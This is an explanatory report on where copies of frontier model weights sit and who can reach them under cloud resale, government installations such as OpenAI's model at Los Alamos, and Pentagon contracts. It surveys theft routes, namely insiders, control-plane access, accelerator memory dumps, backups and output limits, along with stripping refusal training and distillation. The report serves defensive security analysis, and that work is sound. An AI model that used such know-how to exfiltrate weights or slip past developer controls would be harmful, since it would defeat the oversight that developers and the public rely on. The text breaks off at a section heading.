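# Frontier Model Weights in Other Parties' Data Centers: Cloud Resale, Government Installations and Overseas Sites

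## What are model weights, and who can reach a copy on a server?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training and uses to turn an input into an output. A large language model such as Claude or GPT consists mostly of these numbers, hundreds of billions of them or more, saved in a set of files. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it requires machines with the weights loaded in memory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their most capable ("frontier") models secret and sell access to the models' answers.

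To sell a model's answers, a developer has to put its weights on a server. Developers sell frontier models through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, the model platforms of three large cloud companies. They also install models in government facilities and plan to serve them from foreign data centers such as Stargate UAE. Many of these arrangements leave a working copy of the weights in a building, or under an operator, that the developer does not control. How much this matters depends on what a thief would gain from a copy and who has enough access to steal one.

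### What a stolen copy gives its holder

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, explains why the weights deserve more protection than a developer's other secrets. They are the product of the data, research and computing that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that work and expense but still needs the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and hardware for inference, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from their structure.

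Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice that someone has copied the weights. Nobody can recall a leaked or stolen copy, and whoever holds it can make unlimited further copies. By 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, lists no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, apparently because it uses a stricter definition that excludes such leaks. The absence of confirmed thefts offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

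The developer's controls also don't work on a stolen copy. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, and according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. Users already remove the safety constraints from models that companies publish openly. Monitoring and account bans work only on people who use the developer's service. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported their accounts. Anthropic could not have detected or banned them this way if they had been running a stolen copy.

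The size of the weights offers some protection, because a trillion weights at 16 bits each fill two terabytes, and moving that much data is conspicuous. But RAND warned that a version reduced to four bits per weight still performs decently, and that a fraction of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. One of its proposals was to limit each approved researcher to one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, a single researcher would need more than 80 years to copy out a terabyte. Fifty researchers, RAND's example of a cap on accounts, would need 20 months if they acted together.

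### Theft, misuse and imitation

Theft of weights means ending up with the file. Press accounts of AI security often concern something else.

People can misuse a model without taking a copy of its weights. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model in limited release, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Nothing reported suggests that anyone obtained the weights. A company can end this kind of misuse by revoking the credentials, but that would not stop someone who had a copy of the weights.

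A rival can also imitate a model by collecting its answers in bulk and training a different model on them, which is called distillation. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that the NSA, CISA and FBI had accused China-based AI companies of doing this to American models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies named six firms, and the targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The imitator needs its own training hardware and gets an approximation of the original. Distillation requires no physical access to the server, so guarding the building better does not prevent it.

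RAND's list of threats to model weights includes distillation, and also extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out its actual parameters. Any count of threats based on RAND's list will therefore include some that have little to do with where the weights are stored. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain.

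### One copy, from stored file to deletion

A copy begins as an encrypted file on a storage server. Even RAND's lowest benchmark assumes that the server usually belongs to a cloud company. The developer's engineers can reach the file if their work requires it, and so can an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account. The cloud company's storage administrators, or a technician who removes a disk, can also reach the file but cannot use it without the key. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people a developer should authorize. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

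Someone has to send the weights file to each site that will serve customers. Encryption should make the file useless to the network companies that carry it, but staff at both ends and the suppliers of the encryption equipment might still be able to get a usable copy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defense against the most capable states, would require two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between facilities. For large transfers out of the zones that hold weights, it would require encrypted physical media, which adds couriers to the people who handle a copy.

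Encryption stops protecting the weights when the model has to run. Inference needs the actual values, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains, and methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too immature for models of this size. So the serving machine obtains the key and decrypts the file. Anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read the weights without having the key. The AI developer Cohere's *Security Model* describes the infrastructure provider in a conventional deployment as able to read anything in the host's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using hardware to shut out even the machine's administrator.

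The weights then move from the server's main processor to its accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that protecting the main processor alone is not enough, because weights, prompts and intermediate results also pass through the accelerators' memory. Diagnostic features such as memory dumps, which engineers use to find faults, can expose what that memory holds. The security of the weights therefore also depends on the companies that supply the chips, their built-in software and the serving programs, and on anyone who can touch the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial accelerators leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

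While the site takes requests, the weights stay in memory, and the operator's staff install updates and repair faults. An administrator who isn't allowed to log in to a machine may still have access to the control plane, the tools for managing machines from outside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that such an administrator may be able to use it to duplicate a service or change its security settings. Customers receive only text, but an outsider may find a flaw in the serving software that gives them further access.

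Deletion gets the least attention. Erasing the working file leaves backups intact, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that insecure backups can defeat protections that held throughout inference. The people to worry about are the operator's backup administrators and whoever handles retired disks. The developer can make any leftover encrypted copies useless by destroying the key, but that does not affect a readable copy someone saved along the way, and a developer that does not run the storage cannot directly check whether one exists.

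### Three questions to ask of any deployment

Most of the differences between one deployment and another come down to three questions.

- Who controls the building? The answer identifies the host, whose guards and technicians can get to the hardware.
- Who operates the inference? The operator's staff and software handle the weights in readable form.
- Who holds the decryption keys? The holder can refuse to let a copy run, and can make an encrypted copy worthless.

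In the baseline case, a developer rents machines from a cloud company and serves its own model on them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify this as infrastructure-as-a-service and distinguish it from a cloud company's own inference service, such as Bedrock, for which Amazon makes its own copy of the model.

In the baseline, the cloud company controls the building and the developer runs the inference. The developer's engineers choose the serving software, start it and watch the traffic. The developer also holds the keys, but they may well be stored in the cloud company's system, since cloud companies rent out key management as a service. That system releases the keys under rules that the developer writes.

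The baseline therefore already involves trusting another company's staff and suppliers, and sometimes those of several companies. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and was running models on three families of chips. As elsiejang1 concludes, the weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or site holding a copy, at least when a thief can freely choose a target. A new site should therefore be judged by how much risk it adds to that of the existing copies, since these developers would not otherwise be keeping the weights at a single site they alone control.

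### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from RAND's 2024 report. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes the security measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption, and a log of who opened the weights |
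| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Storage on servers only, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central storage locations, and interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, and confidential computing when available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

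To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. It offered the result as an aid to calibration and explicitly not as a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

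Rented cloud machines can easily meet RAND's lower security levels. An ordinary cloud data center satisfies the SL2 rule on guards and authorized entry, but SL2 does not account for insiders. At SL3, RAND wants weights kept on machines that the developer shares with no other organization, and physical security handled by the developer or a high-end security firm rather than the building's owner. A developer can pay a cloud company for unshared machines, but the physical security requirement is harder to meet in a building that the cloud company owns and guards.

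Researchers still use the scale and have been turning it into engineering requirements. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) translates SL3 into 262 controls against 31 attack vectors, which RAND considers feasible within six to 12 months. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to research know-how, which is not stored in a single file.

In 2024, RAND called SL5 unachievable. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit effort behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, now aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, while according to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), builders could construct a purpose-built SL5 inference site today with proven technologies. The two projects differ in scope. RAND's design protects finished models at a specialized site for national security and emergency response. The Task Force's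 network must also support training and research, and it has no connection to outside networks, so it does not cover models sold to the public over the internet.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* currently puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, with a few SL4-type measures at Anthropic. In an undated talk, *Security*, the Task Force's lead gave a lower estimate, saying most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She added that the companies do not publish their level, so both estimates are informed guesses by outsiders.

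## Where do the weights go when a model is sold through a cloud platform?

A developer that serves its model from rented machines already keeps its weights in another company's building, but its own staff run the inference. Selling the model through the cloud company's platform can change who runs it. With Amazon Bedrock, Amazon receives the model and runs it. With several other products, some with confusingly similar names, the developer still runs the model, and the cloud company may do little more than check logins and handle billing.

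The cloud companies write their documentation mainly for customers who worry about what happens to their prompts, and it rarely mentions weights. Readers have to infer the location of any copies of the weights from statements about who runs a service and where it processes requests.

### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, gives the clearest public account. AWS's *Data protection* describes "model deployment accounts", which the Bedrock team owns and operates in AWS's own cloud. Each Region (AWS's term for a cluster of data centers in one area) where Bedrock is available has one such account for each developer that supplies models. After a developer delivers a model to AWS, Bedrock puts a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in these accounts. The developer cannot access the accounts.

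Inference software can't answer a request without the model's weights, so they must arrive with the software or separately, although the passage never uses the word "weights". Programmers use "deep copy" to mean duplicating the contents of something instead of storing a pointer to the original. If AWS means it in that sense, an account that serves a model has its own complete copy, and the developer could not disable that copy by deleting the file it originally supplied.

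So AWS controls the building and operates the inference. It is less clear who holds the encryption keys for the weights. Bedrock has to start the model on more machines when demand rises, inside accounts that the developer can't enter, so AWS's systems must be able to obtain the key. A developer could run its own key service and approve each release of the key, but *Data protection* mentions no such step. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication for software developers, lists AWS's key management among the controls that Bedrock customers get, but it describes keys that protect the customers' stored data, not the weights.

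The arrangement also limits what the developer can find out about access to its weights. Even RAND's lowest security level calls for a log of who opened the weights. On Bedrock, AWS would have to keep that log, and it says developers can't see Bedrock's logs. Unless its contract provides for other reports, a developer would depend on AWS to notice a theft and report it.

AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) promises "zero operator data access", meaning that neither AWS's operators nor Anthropic's can see customers' prompts and responses. The announcement does not extend that promise to the weights. Whether technical limits on staff could also protect the weights is a separate question.

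As AWS describes Bedrock's deployment accounts, the model stays with the Bedrock team, and customers only send requests to it. A common description of Bedrock could suggest that the customer receives a copy. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that with Bedrock or Vertex AI, "inference runs in your cloud tenant", and a tenant is a customer's own section of a cloud.

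### Claude Platform on AWS

AWS customers can also buy Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, a service Anthropic operates. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS checks the customer's identity, controls access and handles billing, while Anthropic runs the models and sets the usage limits. New models usually appear there on the day Anthropic releases them, whereas releases on Bedrock follow Amazon's schedule.

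When Anthropic launched the service, *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* said that data "is processed outside the AWS boundary", and that Bedrock operates within it. This boundary concerns who is responsible for customers' data. In its comparison of the two services, AWS calls the Claude Platform a third-party offering and excludes it from AWS's certifications and audit reports. A service outside the boundary can still run on Amazon's hardware in an Amazon building.

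Anthropic says that it now runs inference and stores customers' content on AWS infrastructure, and it remains the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. For workspaces (a customer's separate project areas) created before September 18, 2026, Anthropic might still run inference outside AWS, and the documentation doesn't say whose machines it would use. Customers can choose the broad geographic area where a request is processed, but that doesn't identify whose machines process it.

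For a newer workspace, Amazon controls the building, while Anthropic operates the inference and presumably controls the keys, as in the rented-cloud baseline. The service has its own pool of capacity, separate from Bedrock and from Anthropic's direct service. This pool increases the number of machines that hold the weights in memory, but the staff who run those machines already run Claude elsewhere.

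### Claude in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry offers Claude in two forms, "hosted on Azure" (Microsoft's cloud) and "hosted on Anthropic". According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates both, including the one hosted on Azure, and they differ in the infrastructure they run on.

When Claude is hosted on Azure, it runs on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft confirms that Azure processes the inference and Anthropic operates it, and says that Claude runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra systems. Microsoft's technicians can therefore reach hardware that holds the weights in memory, but Microsoft does not run the serving software. This again resembles the baseline, with Microsoft renting out the machines.

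The location of a model labeled "Hosted on Anthropic" is harder to determine. The label means that Anthropic is responsible for the service, but Anthropic's guide says only that the service runs on "Anthropic infrastructure". Anthropic also runs its models on Amazon's and Google's machines, so a customer who buys Claude from Microsoft could be getting answers from a data center owned by Amazon or Google.

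Hosting on Azure is the newer of Foundry's two hosting options. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* explains that "hosted on Anthropic" was previously Foundry's preview version, and that the company wants both options eventually to offer the same models and features. In late November 2026, Anthropic listed 18 Claude models on Foundry but offered only seven of them on Azure. The other 11 included every Fable and Mythos model, so Anthropic's most capable models were available through Foundry only on its own infrastructure.

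When a model is available both ways, a customer who accepts the default settings gets Azure hosting. Small choices in a sales portal can therefore affect where customers use a model, and so where Anthropic needs to load its weights.

### OpenAI's models on Azure and Bedrock

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure as its own service and runs the inference itself, which InfoQ contrasts with the arrangement for Claude. Microsoft is therefore both host and operator, as AWS is with Bedrock.

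Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft also has rights to use OpenAI's models and products, including model weights, through 2032. These rights make it less likely that OpenAI could withdraw its weights if it came to doubt Microsoft's security, but they don't show where the weights are stored.

Since June 2026, Amazon has been a second outside operator. AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) announced the models on June 1 and said GPT-5.5 runs on Bedrock's own inference engine. AWS's description of its deployment accounts makes no exception for OpenAI. Together, these statements strongly suggest that AWS holds working copies of the weights in accounts OpenAI can't enter, although neither says so outright.

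The launch also offered a rare chance to locate a frontier model from public documents. AWS said in *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 models, and Codex* that all processing would stay within the Region a customer selected. It offered GPT-5.5 only in Ohio, and GPT-5.4 in Ohio and Oregon. If both statements were accurate, the Ohio Region had a working copy of GPT-5.5 on launch day. Ten days later, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models now available* (2026) added the Northern Virginia Region for both models.

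By August, the copies had become harder to locate. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) introduced global routing for OpenAI's models at a lower price than processing in a single Region. HKU SPACE's *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of AWS's explanation, says that a global request can go to any supported commercial Region "where the model is deployed". AInauten's summary of the same post puts GPT-5.6 in more than 25 Regions. With global routing, that is the number of Regions customers can send requests from, and fewer Regions may hold the weights.

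### Claude and other partner models on Google Vertex AI

Google also sells Claude in two versions through Vertex AI, which newer documents call Agent Platform. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* says that Google operates the "Google managed" version. With the "Anthropic managed" version, customers use Google's logins and billing to reach Anthropic's own service. Inference for that version also runs on Google Cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

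In its introduction to the two versions, Google Cloud advertises "in-boundary data processing" only for the one that Google manages. Both run on Google's cloud, so the phrase must again describe responsibility for customers' data. Other sources are needed to establish where the machines are.

Google controls the building and runs the inference for the Google-managed version. It has published much less than AWS about how the model gets there. Google Cloud's guide to "partner models" (models from other developers) describes them as managed services that don't require customers to have their own infrastructure. In the guide, Google promises not to share prompts and responses with third parties. The guide doesn't cover where Google stores the weights, whether the developer can reach them, or who holds the keys.

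The guide is also vague about location. It says that Google stores customers' data in the region they select, but that where the data is processed may vary. With the global endpoint (the address customers send requests to), Google can serve a request from any region that supports the model. Google Cloud's product page for Claude repeats that customers have nothing to install, but does not describe what Google installs.

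Because of these gaps, a reader of the public documents can't check how Google protects the weights. The gaps don't show that it protects them badly. A cloud company has good reason not to publish where it keeps its most valuable files, and Google's contract with Anthropic may well cover storage, access and keys in detail. Google, which operates the platform, also competes directly with Anthropic through its own Gemini models. xAI, another of Google's rivals, sells its Grok models there too, according to the partner guide.

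### How many regions offer one model

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is available on all three platforms. In early November 2026, AWS's *Claude Opus 5* listed 35 Regions from which customers could call the model on Bedrock. Its routing details show that this count is weak evidence of how many copies of the weights exist.

In six of the 35 Regions, a customer can keep all processing within the Region: N. Virginia, Ireland, Stockholm, Melbourne, Seoul and one of the two US government Regions. AWS also routes requests within four wider areas (the United States with Canada, Europe, Australia and India) and names the Regions that can receive them. Together with the first six, these make 20 Regions where AWS says inference can take place.

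The remaining 15 Regions are uncertain. Fourteen of them, including Tokyo, Singapore, São Paulo, Bahrain and the UAE, offer only global routing, and AWS does not name its destinations. The page also gives no destinations for the last one, the second government Region. A customer in the UAE can send a request to the local Bedrock address and get an answer from Opus 5, but this doesn't show whether there is a copy of Opus 5 in the UAE.

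Routing rules can also reveal where copies of the weights are. On AWS, a request to Opus 5 sent from Ireland can go to six European Regions, not including London. A request sent from London can go to the same six or stay in London. So AWS can run Opus 5 in London, though it never routes requests there from elsewhere in Europe and doesn't guarantee that requests from London will be processed locally.

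The August version of AWS's *Claude Opus 5* listed 33 Regions, four of them with single-Region processing. By November AWS had added the two government Regions to the list, along with single-Region processing in Seoul and in one of the government Regions.

Google and Microsoft publish less detail for the same model. Anthropic says that Google's single-region endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, so Opus 5 customers must choose a global, United States or European Union endpoint. For Azure-hosted Claude, customers can choose either global or the United States. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ said the Azure deployment was in Sweden but that inference could happen anywhere.

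A customer can therefore choose among 35 Regions on Bedrock, three areas on Google and two on Foundry. These counts don't show which company has spread the weights most widely, because each area may contain many regions, and a company that publishes less detail gets a lower count.

The figure of 20 for Bedrock counts Regions, not copies of the weights. A Region can contain many data center buildings, and a popular model needs many groups of servers, each with the weights in memory. The number of loaded copies depends largely on demand and can change within a day even if the list of Regions doesn't. Deployment accounts may also hold encrypted copies that aren't serving any requests. AWS says it has an account for each developer in every Bedrock Region, but it doesn't say that every account contains every model.

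The number of separate buildings and teams that have a copy is probably a better guide to the risk of theft than the number of loaded copies. Doubling the servers in Ohio would double the copies there, but mostly the same guards and administrators would look after them. A first server in Melbourne adds only one copy, but also a new building, new technicians and a different country's laws. The 20 named Regions are a better starting point for judging this risk than the 35, although they don't give the number of buildings.

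### What resale adds to renting

Bedrock, Google-managed Claude and OpenAI's service on Azure each give the weights a new operator. The company may be familiar, because a developer that already rents from Amazon has Amazon's guards and technicians around its machines. What changes is the access of the company's software staff. Engineers who could previously see a rented machine only from the outside now install the model, choose the program that serves it and repair it when it fails. (Whether such people count as the developer's insiders is disputed.)

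A new operator also uses its own serving software. Bedrock runs Claude and GPT models on an engine that Amazon built, so a flaw in that engine could expose the weights even if the developer's own software protects them well. A developer that sells through several platforms depends on each operator to find and fix such flaws.

The operator may also influence how long a copy stays in use. AWS says Opus 5 will remain on Bedrock until at least July 24, 2027. Google sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it manages, and Anthropic warns that these can differ from its own schedule. In November 2026, Google's list still included Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which were absent from Anthropic's lists for Foundry and for Claude Platform on AWS. Old weights matter less as better models appear, but keeping them in service longer gives someone more time to steal them.

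Anthropic's staff run Azure-hosted Claude in Microsoft's buildings, so the arrangement adds locations for the weights but no new operator. How much it adds depends on whether Anthropic already served Claude to its own customers from the same Azure sites, which isn't clear from the announcements.

The remaining arrangements are Claude Platform on AWS, the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud and Foundry's "hosted on Anthropic". These mainly change who bills the customer. The weights stay with Anthropic as operator, on the kind of machines it rents anyway. Extra sales may lead Anthropic to rent more machines, but direct sales could do the same.

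Many customers want the cloud provider to run the model, although developers would presumably prefer to run it themselves on every platform if security of the weights were the only concern. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry because inference may happen outside Europe. A commenter in Germany expected companies there to object to Anthropic operating the model, and found OpenAI's models on Azure much easier to get approved. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organizations that need AWS to be the only company handling their data.

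Keeping their information from the developer is a reasonable precaution for these customers. The simplest way is to have the cloud company run the model, which requires giving it a working copy. Confidential computing might eventually remove the conflict between protecting customers' data and protecting the weights, by hiding the prompts from the developer and the weights from the cloud company. Until then, the customers with the strictest data rules will tend to push developers towards arrangements that give more organizations access to the weights.

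The table applies the three control questions to each arrangement. The public documentation does not specify who controls the keys to the weights, so the answers in that column are inferences from who runs the service.

| Arrangement | Who controls the building? | Who operates the inference? | Who probably controls the keys? | What it adds to renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service on rented machines (baseline) | Cloud company | Developer | Developer | – |
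| Claude on Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | A new operator, and probably more locations |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | A new operator, and probably more locations |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon; unclear for some older workspaces | Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly a new bill |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic | Possibly more locations |
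| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Not stated | Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly a new bill |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | A new operator with long-term rights to the models |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Google | A new operator, and possibly more locations |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly a new bill |

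## What changes when a model runs inside a government's own facility?

Government agencies are often not allowed to put secret information into an ordinary commercial cloud service. To use a frontier model on that information, an agency has to run the model on a system it has authorized for secrets. A copy of the weights then sits on the agency's network, and sometimes in its building, where the developer has much less access to it.

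### Government regions, classified clouds and agency-owned machines

A government region is a part of a commercial cloud reserved for public agencies and their contractors. AWS has two in the United States, and at least one of them has a working copy of Claude Opus 5. Little else changes for the weights, because Amazon still controls the building and runs the inference, as it does everywhere on Bedrock. It may screen the staff more strictly.

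A classified cloud uses a cloud company's technology on a network the government has authorized for secrets. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, has authorized its first one, with AWS. Jamison (2026), in *NNSA's Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission*, describes it as the first cloud platform allowed to process Secret/Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons information. It will host the agency's first projects for the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. Neither FedScoop nor Jamison identifies the models it will run, the owner of the building or the people who will administer it. Even when a familiar company like Amazon operates it, such a cloud can put a developer's weights in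 a new building and give a new group of administrators access to them.

An agency can also run a model on its own computer. This is the biggest change for the developer, because the agency's administrators then control the machine. The best-documented example is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put a reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would deploy the model with Microsoft. Researchers at the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said Venado would move to a classified network.

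In May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Vox published in April 2026 after its reporter visited the site. Delivering weights by courier keeps the file off outside networks, and it is practical because even a very large model fits on a handful of drives. Vox doesn't mention whether OpenAI encrypted the drives or what happened to them after the installation. A drive kept as a backup would be another copy to guard.

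Public accounts differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, "after moving to a classified network earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August and reports that researchers had used the system for a wide range of science before then. If Vox is right, the weights may have spent up to three months on a less restricted network, although Vox also says the laboratory's computers are generally closed off from the internet.

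Public sources only partly show who administers the copy. Triad National Security manages the laboratory for the NNSA, so the host is a government contractor. The laboratory has its own director for high performance computing, whose center houses six supercomputers in one 44,000-square-foot room. People who maintain the other five machines presumably work within reach of Venado.

It is harder to establish who runs the inference. OpenAI wrote that it would "deploy" the model with Microsoft, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* described the arrangement the same way. Los Alamos wrote that it had entered the partnership to "install" the models. Either word could mean a few days of setup, after which the laboratory's staff would run the service alone. OpenAI also promised that researchers with security clearances would review use cases and advise on safety,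 but they could do that without administering the machine. The most likely arrangement is that the laboratory's staff keep the model running and call on OpenAI or Microsoft when they need help. None of the parties has said who holds the decryption keys, if the installation uses any.

Scientists use o3 from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT, so they receive text and not the model's weights. But Venado also runs nuclear weapons simulations for researchers at three laboratories, which makes it a poor fit for RAND's SL3 rule on unshared machines. The laboratory could reduce the problem by reserving some of Venado's 2,560 combined processor and accelerator units for the model, but it hasn't published how it divides them.

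The update process is also undocumented. A machine without an internet connection can't download a new model, so a replacement for o3 or a fix to the serving software would presumably come by courier, as o3 did, or through a controlled transfer point.

The model was in use when Vox visited in January 2026. Gary Grider, who directs high performance computing at Los Alamos, said demand had been overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised how fast people became dependent on it. That dependence affects the security of the weights, because a laboratory that relies on a model will be reluctant to shut it down over a suspected flaw.

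Isolation has also created demand for more machines. Moving Venado to the secure network cut off several research projects that used it, and Vox gives this as one big reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less classified science. Vox expected them in summer 2026, but NNSA (2026) announced in July that only a first test server would arrive that summer, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028. The announcement names Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NVIDIA as partners but no AI developer, so it is too early to assume that either machine will host closed weights. One isolated machine can't serve both secret and open research, so a laboratory that wants a frontier model for both needs either a second copy or an outside service.

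Venado will also need replacing, probably between 2027 and 2029. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NVIDIA built it in 2024, and Grider's machines now last three to five years, down from five or six, according to Vox. Someone will then have to find and destroy every copy of the weights on its storage and backups. Storage that has held nuclear secrets normally stays in government custody until it is destroyed, so a disk is less likely to be carelessly discarded than at a commercial site. OpenAI would probably have to trust the laboratory's assurance that every copy had been destroyed.

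### Products for a customer's own building

The Los Alamos installation was custom-made, but Google offers a similar arrangement as a product. In April 2025 it announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software for a customer's own premises. Each installation puts a closed model in a building that the customer guards. One version is air-gapped and works without a connection to the internet or to Google.

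Google specifies the machines, so it can build in encryption and checks on the software before the weights unlock. OpenAI did not have this advantage with Venado, which was already in place when the two sides made their agreement. These measures may not stop a customer with physical access. They matter more for a product that Google hopes to sell many times than for a single installation, because not every buyer will have Los Alamos's experience in guarding secrets. Buyers of air-gapped equipment also have little reason to publish where they keep it, so outsiders can't easily count the copies of the weights.

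### The Pentagon's terms

The US Department of Defense has sought access to frontier models on a larger scale. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In 2025, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed to develop military prototypes of their models, and OpenAI's deal was worth up to $200 million over two years. In 2026, the Pentagon tried to expand these agreements and put the models on its classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed whether and how the company could restrict military uses.

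OpenAI announced its own agreement days later. It does limit deployment to the cloud, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. The company will not put its models on edge devices, computers in the field such as the ones aboard a drone.

OpenAI's stated reasons concern how the military uses the models. The company pointed out that edge devices could be used in autonomous lethal weapons. It had ruled out letting its technology direct such weapons, along with mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions. In the cloud, OpenAI can run and update classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's requests and answers, to check that the military respects these limits. It keeps control of this safety software, and engineers with clearances support the government on site. OpenAI argued that this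 made its limits more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract, though this is a competitor's view.

The restriction also helps protect the weights from theft, although that was not among these reasons. An enemy that captures a drone also captures any model on board, and an army may have thousands of such devices. Keeping the weights in data centers avoids that kind of loss. It also keeps OpenAI's staff involved with the copies, which may not be the case at Los Alamos.

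However, a classified cloud can run in a government facility or a commercial one, and the terms that Outlook Business quotes don't identify the cloud company or the site. Those terms also apply only to the Pentagon deal. OpenAI's agreement with the nuclear laboratories, made more than a year earlier, put a model on a government supercomputer, so "cloud-only" doesn't describe all of the company's work for the US government.

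Biddle's main finding also raises a question about what is on the classified network. One version of the contract asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom turn down military requests. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number. OpenAI says that the clause came from an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the publication's copy was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

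OpenAI has said that it is not giving the Pentagon models without safety training. If it ever did, the classified network might hold different weights from those of the public model. Having those weights stolen would be worse than losing the public model's, but perhaps not by much, since a thief could remove the public model's refusals anyway.

### How isolation protects the weights

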